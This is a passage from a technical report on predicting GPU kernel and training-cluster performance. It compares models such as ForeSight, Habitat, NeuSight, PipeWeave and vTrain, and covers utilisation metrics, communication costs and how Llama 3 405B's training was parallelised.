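NVIDIA's profilers hide such differences because they report only totals, averages and extremes. Wang and colleagues found that the profiling software collects a value for each unit before combining them. UnitSight, which produced the per-SM counts for the H20 attention kernel, reads those values from the profiler's memory. On an H20, its combined values exactly matched NVIDIA's for tens of thousands of metrics. In a test that read from one L2 slice at a time, it assigned at least 99.99% of the traffic to the correct slice.

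### The issue interval and the memory latency

ForeSight calculates the average number of cycles between two instructions of the same warp, called the issue interval τ:

τ = f + s + Σ τₖ + b + m.

All the terms are averages per instruction:

- f is the fixed-latency stall, which ForeSight copies from the profile.
- s is the wait for results from the special function units. It is also fixed, but it comes from a microbenchmark because UnitSight has no counter for it.
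- τₖ is the time lost to queueing at unit k of the SM, such as a scheduler, an arithmetic unit or the L1 cache.
- b is the wait at barriers for the slower warps of the block. It equals the expected time of the slowest warp minus the average time, multiplied by the number of barriers per instruction.
- m is the wait for data from the L2 cache or main memory, less the time the warp spends on instructions that don't need the data.

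The queueing times and the issue interval depend on each other, since warps that issue faster make the queues longer. ForeSight solves for both with mean value analysis, a standard method from queueing theory that starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the values converge.

Suppose each instruction has 10 cycles of stalls, regardless of the number of warps, and needs one shared unit for 2 cycles. A single warp issues an instruction every 12 cycles, and with two warps, each issues one every 12.4 cycles. With eight warps, the unit needs 16 cycles to serve one instruction from each, and the method gives an interval of about 18 cycles between instructions from the same warp.

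The memory latency of an SM is

R = L₀ + Σ vₖ × qₖ,

where L₀ is the latency without any queueing, vₖ is the average number of times a request visits memory unit k, and qₖ is the average wait there. If L₀ is 600 cycles, every request waits 50 cycles at an L2 slice, and half of them go on to wait 200 cycles at a memory channel, the latency is 600 + 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 750 cycles.

Wang and colleagues used microbenchmarks to measure how qₖ grows with the number of requests per cycle. That number depends on how fast the SMs run, which depends on R, so ForeSight also repeats this calculation until the request rate and R are consistent. If the cache size or the set of active SMs changes, ForeSight uses recorded addresses and reuse distances to estimate how the number of requests reaching each unit changes.

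### Replaying the thread blocks

These equations describe the kernel at one moment, so to get a running time, ForeSight simulates how the GPU assigns thread blocks. It assigns each block in order to the SM with the fewest blocks, up to the number that fits on an SM. It also divides the kernel's code into phases at barriers and at the start and end of outer loops, because a block may mostly load data in one phase and mostly calculate in another.

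The speeds change only when a block starts, ends or enters a new phase. Suppose one block on an SM has 1,000 instructions left in its phase and runs at 0.5 per cycle, while another has 600 left and runs at 0.4. They need 2,000 and 1,500 cycles, so if nothing happens sooner on another SM, ForeSight jumps ahead 1,500 cycles and recalculates all the speeds. It also varies the amount of work per block slightly, since real blocks don't finish at exactly the same time. The kernel's running time is the time when the last block ends plus a fixed launch time.

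For kernels with specialised copying and arithmetic warps, ForeSight instead follows each warp from one synchronisation to the next. A copy takes a time R, plus its size divided by the copying unit's bandwidth. A matrix instruction takes its operation count divided by the matrix unit's throughput.

### How accurate ForeSight is

Wang and colleagues tested 50 workloads, 47 of them operations from language models, on nine GPUs. They limited the number of SMs, lowered the clock, divided GPUs into smaller partitions and predicted times from one GPU to another of the same architecture. In every case they could compare the prediction with a measured time.

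| Model | MAPE | Median time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | 8.3% | 26 s |
| Habitat | 14.1% | under 5 s |
| Accel-Sim | 32.3% | 1,272 s |
| Roofline | 34.3% | under 5 s |
| AMALI | 47.0% | 108 s |
| GCoM | 73.8% | 40 s |

The rows cover somewhat different tests because Accel-Sim, AMALI and GCoM didn't support the Blackwell GPUs. Accel-Sim 2.0 does support Blackwell, so Wang and colleagues probably used an older version. Accel-Sim's average error is also raised by its 103% error on the A100, while its errors on the other five GPUs were between 16% and 30%.

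ForeSight was 49 times as fast as Accel-Sim per prediction, but both first need data from a real GPU. Collecting it took a median of 170 seconds for ForeSight and 233 for Accel-Sim. Including this time, ForeSight was roughly eight times as fast for a single configuration, and its advantage grows with the number of configurations.

Habitat was slightly more accurate than ForeSight on the RTX 4090, and it did well whenever the target was similar to the original GPU. But its error was 47.4% when predicting from an H20 to the 114-SM H100, while ForeSight's error was at most 12.9% for any pair of GPUs. ForeSight did worst when the clock changed, with an error of up to 23.1%. Its error was 2.0% for a complete language model serving 64 requests on an H20 with different numbers of SMs.

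Wang and colleagues then used that workload to search 180 variations of the H20 for the highest performance per cost. The best design had 104 SMs instead of 78, a 10 MB L2 cache instead of 60 MB, and four HBM stacks instead of six. ForeSight predicted that it would have 1.33 times the H20's throughput at 0.747 times the cost, or 1.78 times the performance per cost.

The predicted throughput rose in steps, by 12% between 102 and 104 SMs and by 20% between 126 and 128. Wave quantisation probably explains this. The H20 attention kernel in the previous section had 128 tiles for 16 users, so 64 users would give 512 tiles. These need six rounds on 102 SMs, five on 104 to 126, and four on 128. A kernel that split the work more finely would smooth out the steps, and a different configuration might then be best.

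### Chips that nobody can measure yet

ForeSight needs a real GPU with the same SM design as the target. All of its tests stayed within one architecture, so they don't show whether it could predict the speed of a GPU with a new architecture, whose fixed latencies are unknown. These latencies sometimes hardly change between architectures. Khairy and colleagues list an L1 latency of 28 cycles for both Volta and the next generation, Turing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured 31 cycles on the H20. But L1 latency fell from 80 cycles to 28 between Pascal and Volta.

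If a wrong guess put the SiLU kernel's fixed stalls off by 25%, the sum of its fixed and queueing stalls would be off by about 6% with 114 SMs and 12% with 16, not counting any change in the queues. The error is larger when memory is less busy, because fixed stalls then make up more of the total.

ForeSight's users can enter their own values for a chip's unit throughputs, memory latencies and queueing delays. An engineer at NVIDIA may know these values for a future chip, but anyone else would have to guess them. Wang and colleagues didn't test predictions made from guesses.

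Software also changes with the hardware. On some partitions and GPUs, the language model software used a different kernel or number of thread blocks. Wang and colleagues excluded those workloads, so their results show the effect of new hardware on an unchanged kernel. A new architecture often needs new kernels, such as those that use the B200's tensor memory, and these can't be profiled until someone has written them and has a chip to run them on.

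A simulator can include a unit that doesn't exist yet, but researchers still have to choose the unit's latency and how it interacts with the rest of the chip. When researchers scaled up an older design to imitate a V100 or an H100, mean errors ranged from 36% to 94%.

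## Predicting speed on a new GPU from measurements on old ones

A company often has to order GPUs before it can run anything on them. The datasheet gives a chip's peak throughput, memory bandwidth and number of SMs, but not the latencies used in the previous section's models. The company can instead estimate a program's speed on the new chip by timing many kernels on older GPUs and fitting a formula or a neural network to the results. The methods below differ mainly in how much of the formula comes from known facts about GPUs and how much is fitted to the data.

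### Regression on FLOP and bandwidth

Li, Sun and Jog used straight lines in *Path Forward Beyond Simulators* (2023). For one type of kernel on one GPU, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the work:

time = a + b × FLOP.

For each type of kernel on a given GPU, a linear regression fits the measured times as a + b × FLOPs, where 1/b is roughly the throughput the kernel attains. For a GPU without measurements, a second regression estimates this throughput from memory bandwidth. Predicting a kernel's time on a new GPU therefore requires only the kernel's FLOP count and the GPU's memory bandwidth.

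A regression on bandwidth, fitted to older GPUs, can predict a new GPU's speed as long as manufacturers raise bandwidth and arithmetic throughput together. NVIDIA's H20 has 20% more bandwidth than its H800 but only about 15% of the arithmetic throughput. The regression would predict that a large matrix product runs faster on the H20, but the product should take roughly five to seven times as long.

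Zhang and colleagues tested a linear regression with two inputs, the time the arithmetic would take at peak throughput and the time the data movement would take at full bandwidth. Its mean error was 59.5% even on the GPUs in their training data, and 70.3% on others. One likely reason for the poor fit is that the regression adds the two times, which mostly overlap in a real kernel.

### Scaling a measured time

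Habitat (2021) starts from a real run. The user runs one training step on a GPU they have, and Habitat records the time of each kernel and scales it to the new GPU. For kernels with many waves, the formula is

new time = old time × (B_old / B_new)^γ × (N_old × f_old / (N_new × f_new))^(1 − γ).

B is the memory bandwidth, N is the number of thread blocks the chip can run at once, and f is the clock speed. The exponent γ depends on the kernel's position on the roofline. It is close to 1 for a strongly memory-bound kernel, 0.5 at the ridge point, and close to 0 for a strongly compute-bound kernel.

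The H20 has 78 SMs, and the H800 has 132 SMs and the same clock speed. To predict a kernel's time on the H800 from its time on the H20, the formula multiplies the measured time by 1.2 if the kernel is memory-bound. If the kernel is compute-bound and each SM holds the same number of blocks, the formula multiplies the time by 78/132, or 0.59. This factor is reasonable for ordinary arithmetic, but the formula has no term for work per SM per cycle. Each H800 SM does four times as much matrix work per cycle as an H20 SM, so the factor for a matrix product should be about 0.15.

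Habitat uses a neural network to predict the time for matrix products, convolutions and recurrent layers from the layer's dimensions and a few numbers from the GPU's datasheet. It doesn't use the formula for these because libraries often run different kernels for them on different GPUs.

For the other kernels, the measured time already includes delays that would be hard to calculate. But Wang and colleagues found, when they limited the number of SMs, that scaling every delay by the same factor causes large errors because some delays don't change.

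### Why direct predictions of time extrapolate badly

The paper on NeuSight, a 2025 predictor, tested neural networks that output a running time directly. Their errors were about 71% to 126% for matrix sizes outside the range of the training data.

A neural network can predict times that are far too short for matrix products larger than those in its training data. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough outside the range of the training data, the output of such a network changes linearly, while the time for a large square matrix product grows with the cube of its side. If a network fit the times perfectly up to a side of 1,024 and then continued with the slope it had there, it would predict that a product with a side of 4,096 takes 10 times as long as one with a side of 1,024. The larger product has 64 times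 as many FLOP, so if time grows in proportion, the prediction is 84% too short.

A predicted time can't be more than 100% too short unless it is negative, so an error of 126% means the prediction was either more than twice the measured time or below zero.

New GPUs create the same problem because their specifications often exceed those of every earlier chip. The H200's datasheet lists 989 trillion FLOP/s and 4.8 trillion bytes per second. The next-generation GB200 has 2,250 trillion and 8.0 trillion. A network trained only on data from the H200 and older chips has no examples near the GB200's values.

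### NeuSight: utilisation per tile

NeuSight uses a neural network to predict utilisation and calculates the time from that. It divides a kernel into tiles and works out how many waves they need on the new GPU. The network takes the tile's properties and the GPU's specifications, such as its SM count, bandwidth, L2 size and peak throughput. It outputs two numbers, p and q, which give

utilisation = p − q / number of waves

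tile time = FLOP per tile / (utilisation × roofline limit per SM)

time = number of waves × tile time.

Utilisation, the share of the roofline limit that the kernel reaches, rises towards p as the number of waves increases. For a memory-bound kernel, bandwidth sets that limit.

Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on an H100 takes 16 waves of 256 × 128 tiles. Each tile requires 537 million FLOP, and an SM's share of the peak is 7.5 trillion FLOP/s, so a tile takes at least 72 microseconds. If the network outputs p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the utilisation is 78% and the predicted time is 1.47 milliseconds. NVIDIA's library would take about 1.5 milliseconds at the speed given in the first section. I chose p and q for illustration, so the match is not evidence of NeuSight's accuracy.

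The roofline limit accounts for most of the effect of size and hardware, so the network has less to learn. It also keeps NeuSight from predicting a time shorter than the limit allows. It does little to prevent overestimates, since predicting a utilisation of 39% instead of 78% would double the predicted time.

Zhang and colleagues object that NeuSight treats a tile as a single block of work. In attention, the matrix units and the special function units both affect the speed, but one FLOP count can't show how the work divides between them. NeuSight also predicts standard operations one at a time, while FlashAttention combines several in one kernel. And it assumes that all tiles in a wave take the same amount of time.

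### PipeWeave: demand on each pipeline

PipeWeave, Zhang and colleagues' own predictor, calculates the work for each part of the SM separately. It first divides the kernel into tiles, using its source code when that is public. For NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, the researchers inferred the tiles from profiles of many matrix sizes.

PipeWeave then simulates how the GPU or the kernel assigns the tiles to SMs. This matters for language models in which each token attends only to earlier ones, because tiles near the start of the text have less to do. For each type of arithmetic unit, it calculates

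cycles = operations / operations per cycle,

and for each level of memory it divides bytes by bandwidth. It does this for the whole chip and for the busiest SM.

These numbers go into a small neural network with three hidden layers, one network for each type of kernel. The output is an efficiency between 0 and 1, and

time = theoretical time / efficiency.

In attention, exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications on an H100, but the two take equally long on a B200. PipeWeave's network receives a separate cycle count for each operation, so it doesn't have to infer the new ratio from a single total.

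Zhang and colleagues checked the operation counts against NVIDIA's profiler on an A100 and an H100. The totals were off by at most 0.5%, but the count for the busiest SM was off by 6.3% for FlashAttention-2, which relies on NVIDIA's undocumented hardware scheduler. The counts aren't enough to predict the time without the neural network. Replacing it with a roofline-type estimate made the error 3.5 times as large for matrix products and 2.9 times as large for attention.

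The dataset has about 950,000 measurements from 11 GPUs. Six GPUs supplied the training data, and the other five were used only for testing. PipeWeave's average error was 6.1% on the training GPUs and 11.4% on the test GPUs. The error was higher for attention (15.5%) than for matrix products (8.4%), probably because attention's tiles vary more in length.

The 11.4% figure is weak evidence of how well PipeWeave predicts speed on a new chip. One of the five test GPUs, the H100, is nearly the same as the H800, a training GPU. The researchers list both with the same SM count, clock, bandwidth and matrix throughput, and the error for 8-bit matrix products was 4.1% on the H800 and 4.2% on the H100. The H200, another test GPU, differs from both mainly in its memory. Only the RTX PRO 6000 has an architecture absent from the training data. PipeWeave did fairly well at predicting the speed of a complete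 language model split across two of these chips, with errors of 9.3% and 10.9% on two sets of requests.

A new GPU may also come with new versions of closed-source kernels. PipeWeave then has to use the tile sizes from the most similar GPU in its data.

### Predicting the GB200 from its datasheet

*KernelSight-LM*, published in June 2026, tests a bigger jump. Its researchers measured kernels on the A100, the H200 and the L40S, and predicted their times on the GB200, which uses the newer Blackwell architecture. The formula is

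time = max(η × roofline time, launch time).

The roofline time comes from the GB200's datasheet and includes a correction for partly filled waves. The factor η is a kernel's running time divided by this bound, so it is the inverse of an efficiency. The model predicts η using only ratios, such as the kernel's arithmetic intensity relative to the ridge point, its number of waves and the share of its data that fits in the L2 cache. Ratios are more likely than raw specifications to stay within the range of the training data.

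With only three training GPUs, a large neural network could easily learn patterns that don't carry over to a new GPU. The researchers therefore tried several simple models for each type of kernel and kept the one that best predicted kernel speeds on a training GPU left out of the fit. They also fitted NeuSight's utilisation formula to the same data, using the same roofline. The last column shows the prediction errors for a set of test kernels they later ran on a GB200.

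| Kernel | NeuSight's formula | KernelSight-LM, datasheet only | KernelSight-LM, after measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 13.4% | 12.8% | 2.6% |
| Attention, reading the prompt | 37.1% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Attention, generating text | 26.3% | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Rescaling activations | 15.9% | 13.1% | 2.7% |
| Encoding token positions | 36.7% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
| Mean of all kernel types | 22.0% | 12.1% | 3.8% |

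The mean weights every type of kernel equally, although matrix multiplications take most of the time when a model processes a prompt. For these multiplications, KernelSight-LM was hardly better than NeuSight's formula.

How well η carries over to a new chip depends on the kernel. For matrix products, it averages about 1.3, and the highest value among the GPUs is about 1.3 times the lowest. For attention, it averages 3 to 3.5 and varies by a factor of up to 3.8. The roofline accounts for less than half of attention's running time, and the rest depends on the chip.

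*KernelSight-LM* concludes that attention needs at least one measurement on each new architecture. This is hard to reconcile with its error of only 9.3% when it predicts attention from the datasheet alone. The low error depends on matching the attention kernel that the serving software actually runs on the GB200, which the datasheet doesn't specify. For a chip that nobody has used yet, the error could be closer to the 26.3% of NeuSight's formula.

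For complete language models on the GB200, predictions from the datasheet had a median error of 15.4% for the delay before the first token and 12.8% for the time per later token. The median error for throughput was only 3.0%, partly because a lightly loaded server's throughput depends on how fast requests arrive, regardless of the chip.

### Why the reported errors disagree

NeuSight's developers report an average error of 8.9%. Every later test found a much higher one.

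| Tested by | What they timed | GPUs | NeuSight's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuSight's developers | Complete models, training and inference | Up to the H100's generation | 8.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four types of language model kernel | Six in PipeWeave's training data | 43.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same kernels | Five others | 46.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A complete language model | All eleven | 34.5% |
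| Mo and colleagues | 703 matrix products | Four, including two Blackwell chips | 33.0% |
| *KernelSight-LM* | Eight types of kernel | GB200 | 22.0% |

Part of the gap comes from what each test measured. Errors on single kernels can cancel out in a complete model. If two kernels each take 10 milliseconds and the predictions are 14 and 6, each prediction is off by 40% but the total is exactly right. Zhang and colleagues saw errors cancel this way in NeuSight's predictions. NeuSight's error for one language model with 70 billion weights ranged from 0.5% to 76.5%, depending on the GPU, the software and the requests. Complete models also use a narrower range of matrix sizes than tests of single kernels.

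The kernels and training data differed too. Zhang and colleagues timed kernels from current serving software, including fused attention kernels that NeuSight wasn't designed for. Mo and colleagues retrained NeuSight on FP16 data before testing it. The 22.0% error is for NeuSight's formula with new training data and KernelSight-LM's roofline, and the error on matrix products alone was 13.4%. This suggests that the formula works well for matrix products, and that much of the error in the other tests came from the data or the kernels.

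Researchers also have to adapt a rival method to their own test, and the results can depend on how they do it. Zhang and colleagues report that the roofline's error on matrix products is 127% on the H800 and 11% on the H20. They say the error is larger on the H800 because its matrix units are harder to keep busy. But that would make the predicted times too short, by at most 100%, so some of the predictions must have been far too long.

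A likelier cause is that they gave the roofline PipeWeave's byte counts, which include loads that the L2 cache serves. If all the loads for the matrix product of side 8,192 came from HBM, they would take 3.8 milliseconds on the H800, about 2.5 times the likely running time. On the H20, the arithmetic alone takes 7.5 milliseconds, so the extra bytes wouldn't change the prediction.

In *Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs*, Geimer, Fiz and Stripelis (2026) ran another comparison on 21 consumer GPUs, timing training steps of 51 image models that all the methods could handle. NeuSight's error was 45.1% and Habitat's was 25.2%. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite order on their five test GPUs, where Habitat's error was 86.0%. Habitat's result in the newer test depended on a correction for a difference in timing methods, which improved its predictions by more than 80%.

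Geimer and colleagues were promoting their own method, which needs no trained predictor. They limited an RTX 5090 to the target GPU's number of SMs and clock speed, then ran the program and used the measured time as the prediction. The error was 14.2%, even though they left memory bandwidth unchanged. The method only works if the available GPU is faster than the target, so it can't predict the speed of a future flagship.

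PipeWeave was also less accurate when others tested it, with an error of 22.0% in Mo and colleagues' test. None of these methods has the same error rate in every use. For a new architecture with kernels similar to the old ones, it is more realistic to expect an error of 10% to 25% per kernel than the 6.1% on familiar GPUs.

### How accurate a prediction has to be to choose a chip

Suppose a predictor estimates that a job will take 100 hours on chip X and 85 hours on chip Y. How likely Y is to be faster depends on the size of the prediction errors. The table assumes that the errors on the two chips are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero. The last column shows the ratio of predicted speeds needed for a 95% chance that the chip predicted to be faster really is faster.

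| Mean absolute percentage error | Chance that Y is faster | Predicted speed ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 99% | 1.12 |
| 6.1% | 93% | 1.19 |
| 12.1% | 78% | 1.42 |
| 25.2% | 64% | 2.1 |
| 45% | 58% | 3.7 |

A prediction with 12% error is accurate enough to compare GPU generations by speed alone, because the H100's dense FP16 peak is 3.2 times the A100's and the GB200's is 2.3 times the H100's. Such a prediction is barely accurate enough to compare the H100 with the H200, which has the same arithmetic peak and 1.43 times the bandwidth.

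Prices make the choice harder. If the GB200 ran a job 2.3 times as fast as the H100 but cost twice as much per hour, it would do only about 1.14 times as much work per dollar. With an error of 12.1% in the prediction for each chip, the chance that the GB200 is cheaper for the job would be 73%. If the buyer had already timed the job on an H100, only the GB200's time would be uncertain, and the chance would rise to 80%.

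The assumption of independent errors is often too pessimistic. If a predictor is 20% too low on both chips, their predicted speed ratio is exactly right. Geimer and colleagues also predicted times by scaling a measurement by the ratio of peak FLOP/s, which gave an error of 52.1%. This method still ranked the GPUs almost perfectly for a given model, with an average rank correlation of 0.960, where 1 means the predicted order is exactly right. Their own method reached 0.961 with about a quarter of the error, while Habitat reached 0.843. The 21 GPUs varied widely in speed, though, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than a correct choice between two similar chips.

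Assuming a bell curve is probably too optimistic, because some predictions are much worse than average. Habitat's median error in that test was 17.8%, but one prediction in a hundred was off by more than 185%. A buyer can reduce this risk by predicting the speed of several programs instead of one.

Tuning can also change the comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of PipeWeave to estimate the speed that a well-tuned kernel could reach. They used it to find poorly tuned cases of a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and then searched for better settings for about 70 such cases on each of four GPUs. The kernel became 1.61 times as fast on the A40 but only 1.03 times as fast on the H800. Comparing the two chips on those cases before tuning would therefore have overestimated the H800's lead by a factor of about 1.6, even if the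 predictions were exactly right.

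## How much of the peak a training cluster attains

Large language models train on thousands of GPUs at once. Besides the delays inside each kernel, these GPUs lose time exchanging data, waiting for each other and restarting after failures. Predictors for single GPUs cover little of this lost time. Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2025), in *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*, extended NeuSight to four-GPU servers with an error of 5.4%, but a large run uses thousands of servers. In the training compute identity, most of these losses lower the utilisation, which people measure in several incompatible ways.

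### MFU, HFU and "GPU utilisation"

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the arithmetic that the model itself requires:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP required per token / (number of chips × peak throughput).

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform. It differs from model FLOP utilisation (MFU) mainly because of recomputation. To calculate gradients, a training program needs the activations from the forward pass, which can take up more memory than the GPUs have. The program can discard them and recalculate them when it needs them. The forward pass is a third of the required arithmetic, so recomputing all of it makes HFU four thirds of MFU without training the model any faster.

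In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 530 billion parameters (weights) on 2,240 A100s. With full recomputation, the MFU was 42.1%. They then split the stored activations more evenly between GPUs and recomputed only part of the attention step, which raised the MFU to 54.2%. By the four-thirds rule, the HFU was about 56% before the change and 55% after it, so HFU alone would not have shown that training became 29% faster.

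Monitoring tools show a third figure, usually labelled "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time when at least one kernel was running. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this figure can stay high while MFU drops if the GPU is waiting for memory. An H100 that multiplies a matrix by one vector after another would show 100% utilisation but reach at most 0.34% of its FP16 peak. A GPU also counts as busy while its kernel waits for data from another GPU.

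### Counting the FLOP of a whole run

The first section derived a cost of about 6 FLOP per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the gradients. For a dense transformer, which uses all of its weights for every token, this gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this rule and left out the embedding table, since looking up a token's entry in a table takes no multiplication. The rule also leaves out attention's own matrix products. Suppose a model has L layers of width d and reads texts of S tokens. In each layer, comparing one token's query with S keys takes 2dS FLOP, and averaging S values takes another 2dS. The gradients take twice as much again, so attention adds

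12 × L × d × S FLOP per token.

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) both include this term in their MFU formulas. The term overstates the attention computation in language models by about a factor of two, because each token attends only to earlier ones.

Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers of width 16,384. With texts of 8,192 tokens, the attention term adds 8% to the 2.43 trillion FLOP per token that the simple rule gives, or 4% when counting only attention to earlier tokens. With texts of 131,072 tokens, these figures rise to 134% and 67%. Training programs often block attention between unrelated documents in the same text. With such a mask, attention made up about 2% of the FLOP in the main training phase described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

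A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so the rule uses only the active parameters, those used for a given token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Training it takes about 132 billion FLOP per token, and using the total parameter count would overstate this almost elevenfold.

### The cost of sending data between GPUs

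A simple model of one message between two GPUs is

time = α + bytes / B,

where α is the start-up latency and B the bandwidth of the link. Mo and colleagues use this formula to extend TileSight to several GPUs. Their weighted error was 16.2% for kernels that combine arithmetic and communication, on systems of up to 32 GPUs.

The most common exchange in training is the all-reduce. Each of n GPUs has its own list of numbers, and all of them need the sum of the lists. In a ring all-reduce, the GPUs cut their lists into n pieces. At each step, every GPU passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After n − 1 steps, each GPU has the complete sum for one piece, and another n − 1 steps carry the finished pieces around the ring. Every message contains 1/n of the list, so

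time = 2(n − 1) × α + 2 × (n − 1)/n × bytes / B.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, while the second hardly changes. With 128 GPUs, links of 50 GB/s and a latency of 20 microseconds, the start-up delays add up to 5 milliseconds whatever the size of the list. Moving the data takes 0.04 milliseconds for a 1 MB list and 400 milliseconds for a 10 GB list.

### Five ways to divide the work

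*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s. For most of the training, Meta combined three kinds of parallelism, splitting the model 8 × 16 ways and running 128 copies of it.

Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different part of the batch, the set of texts that the program processes before it updates the weights. The copies then add up their gradients in an all-reduce. When Korthikanti and colleagues went from one copy of their 530-billion-parameter model to eight, the time per step rose from 37.83 seconds to 39.15. If the gradients were in FP32, the ring formula gives 0.53 seconds for the all-reduce, about 40% of the 1.32-second increase. Like the roofline, the formula gives a minimum, because it assumes that links run at full speed and all GPUs start the all-reduce at the same time. Programs can also do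 much of this communication while the GPUs do arithmetic, but that test did not.

In tensor parallelism, several GPUs split every weight matrix. Each layer then needs four all-reduces of its activations, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In Llama 3, each all-reduce covers 268 MB for one text of 8,192 tokens. An H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink, the fast connection inside a server, according to the specifications in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). The four all-reduces over eight GPUs therefore take 4.2 milliseconds per layer, while the layer's arithmetic takes 20 milliseconds at peak throughput. Between servers, each GPU can send only 50 GB/s, so the same all-reduces would take 38 milliseconds, which is why Meta kept each group of eight GPUs inside one server.

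Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, which work like stations on an assembly line. The batch moves through in smaller parts called microbatches. The last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch arrives. The gradients then pass through the stages in reverse order, so at the end of the step the late stages run out of work before the early ones. This idle time is the pipeline bubble. With P stages and M microbatches,

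idle time / working time = (P − 1) / (V × M).

V is the number of separate pieces each GPU's layers are divided into. Smaller pieces let the first microbatch reach the last GPU sooner, but they require more messages.

On 16,384 GPUs, Llama 3 had 16 stages, and each copy of the model processed 16 texts per batch. If each text is one microbatch and V is 1, the GPUs are idle for 48% of the step. If each of a GPU's eight layers is a separate piece, so that V is 8, the bubble adds only 12% to the working time. Meta also ran the model on 8,192 GPUs with half as many copies, so each copy had 32 texts per batch. With V at 8, the formula predicts that going from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs reduces throughput per GPU by 5%. Meta measured a drop of 7%, from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, and attributed it to the smaller batch per copy.

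Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs, so each token's activations have to travel to its experts and back. *LatentMoE* (2026) uses Qwen3-235B-A22B on 64 GB200s as an example. Each token goes to 8 of 128 experts as 4,096 16-bit numbers, so the eight copies total 64 KB. At NVLink's 900 GB/s in each direction, the round trip takes 146 nanoseconds per layer. The experts' arithmetic in the forward pass takes 134 nanoseconds at the 16-bit peak. Over links of 50 GB/s, the round trip would take about 20 times as long as the arithmetic.

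For its longest texts, Meta also split each text among 16 GPUs, a method called context parallelism. The MFU in that phase was 38%.

### Failures and slow machines

All the GPUs in such a run depend on each other, so one failure can stop the whole job. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, or one every three hours. At that rate, a single GPU and the equipment around it would cause one interruption in almost six years, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour.

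Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If that also held during those 54 days, the average interruption took away less than 17 minutes of useful training. Most recoveries were automatic, and only three required significant manual work.

A GPU that slows down but keeps working is harder to notice. It can hold up thousands of others and often looks like a network problem. Throughput also varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because the GPUs lowered their clock speeds in the midday heat.

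### How cluster models combine these costs

A cluster model needs a time for each kernel, a time for each message, and rules for which of them can overlap. *Calculon* (Isaev, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) uses formulas for all three. The other models take more of their inputs from measurements.

*vTrain* (2023) describes a simulator that times the kernels of one layer on a real GPU and reuses the results for the others, since the layers of a language model are identical. It takes communication times within a server from a table of measurements, and estimates those between servers with the bandwidth term of the ring formula. It then arranges the tasks in a dependency graph and steps through them, tracking the elapsed time on each GPU.

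*Lumos* (2025) presents a tool that uses a recording of a real training step to build a graph of which tasks had to wait for which, including cases where communication overlaps with arithmetic. Users can change the number of layers, pipeline stages or model copies in the graph to predict a new step time, but they can't change the degree of tensor parallelism.

*SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs the real training software on one machine and makes it behave as though it were part of a large cluster. This produces the full list of tasks without any real communication. The simulator takes kernel times from measurements and simulates the network packet by packet.

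The developers report these errors:

| Model | Test | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| vTrain | 1,440 configurations on 8 A100s | 8.4% |
| vTrain | Up to 512 A100s | 14.7% |
| Lumos | Replays of runs on up to 512 H100s | 3.3% |
| SimAI | Various, from small labs to large clusters | 1.9% |

More recent results fall in the same range. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) reports an error of 9.9% for published runs on 64 to 3,072 A100s. ByteDance's *Charon* (2026) reports an error below 3.74% for training on a large cluster. *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM* (2025) reports 4.98% on up to 128 A100s, but 9.38% on the same number of newer GH200s.

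Lumos's 3.3% error is the easiest of these results to achieve, because the tool was reproducing steps that it had already recorded. A real prediction can go wrong, as in the vTrain test, where all-reduces took 30% longer during training than when the researchers timed them alone. In a separate comparison of six layouts on 64 to 512 GPUs, the model's predicted times were all 6% to 26% too short, but they still identified the faster layout in all three pairs.

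*LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested two of the models, Calculon and vTrain, on Huawei's Ascend chips. On six configurations of a small language model, the error was 8.9% for Calculon and 1.9% for vTrain, which had kernel measurements from ten other configurations. Both correctly predicted which configuration was fastest. Calculon took 1.8 milliseconds per prediction and vTrain took 25, so either can search thousands of layouts in minutes.

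A low total error can hide large errors in the parts. vTrain's estimate of the communication time that doesn't overlap with arithmetic was off by a factor of about five (an error of 136% on a scale that ends at 200%). The total was still accurate, probably because such communication took little time in these small runs, so it is weak evidence of vTrain's accuracy on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Calculon's memory estimates also ruled out 7 of 20 configurations that had run successfully. An engineer who relied on them could discard the best layout before comparing speeds.

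### A prediction for Llama 3 405B

The numbers in this report are enough to roughly predict the performance of Meta's run. Each step on 16,384 GPUs processed 16.8 million tokens. The prediction assumes that matrix products run at the 716 trillion FLOP/s of NVIDIA's matrix library and attention at FlashAttention-3's 661 trillion. It also assumes that communication runs at the full speed of the links and that nothing overlaps.

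| Part of one training step | Predicted time |
|---|---|
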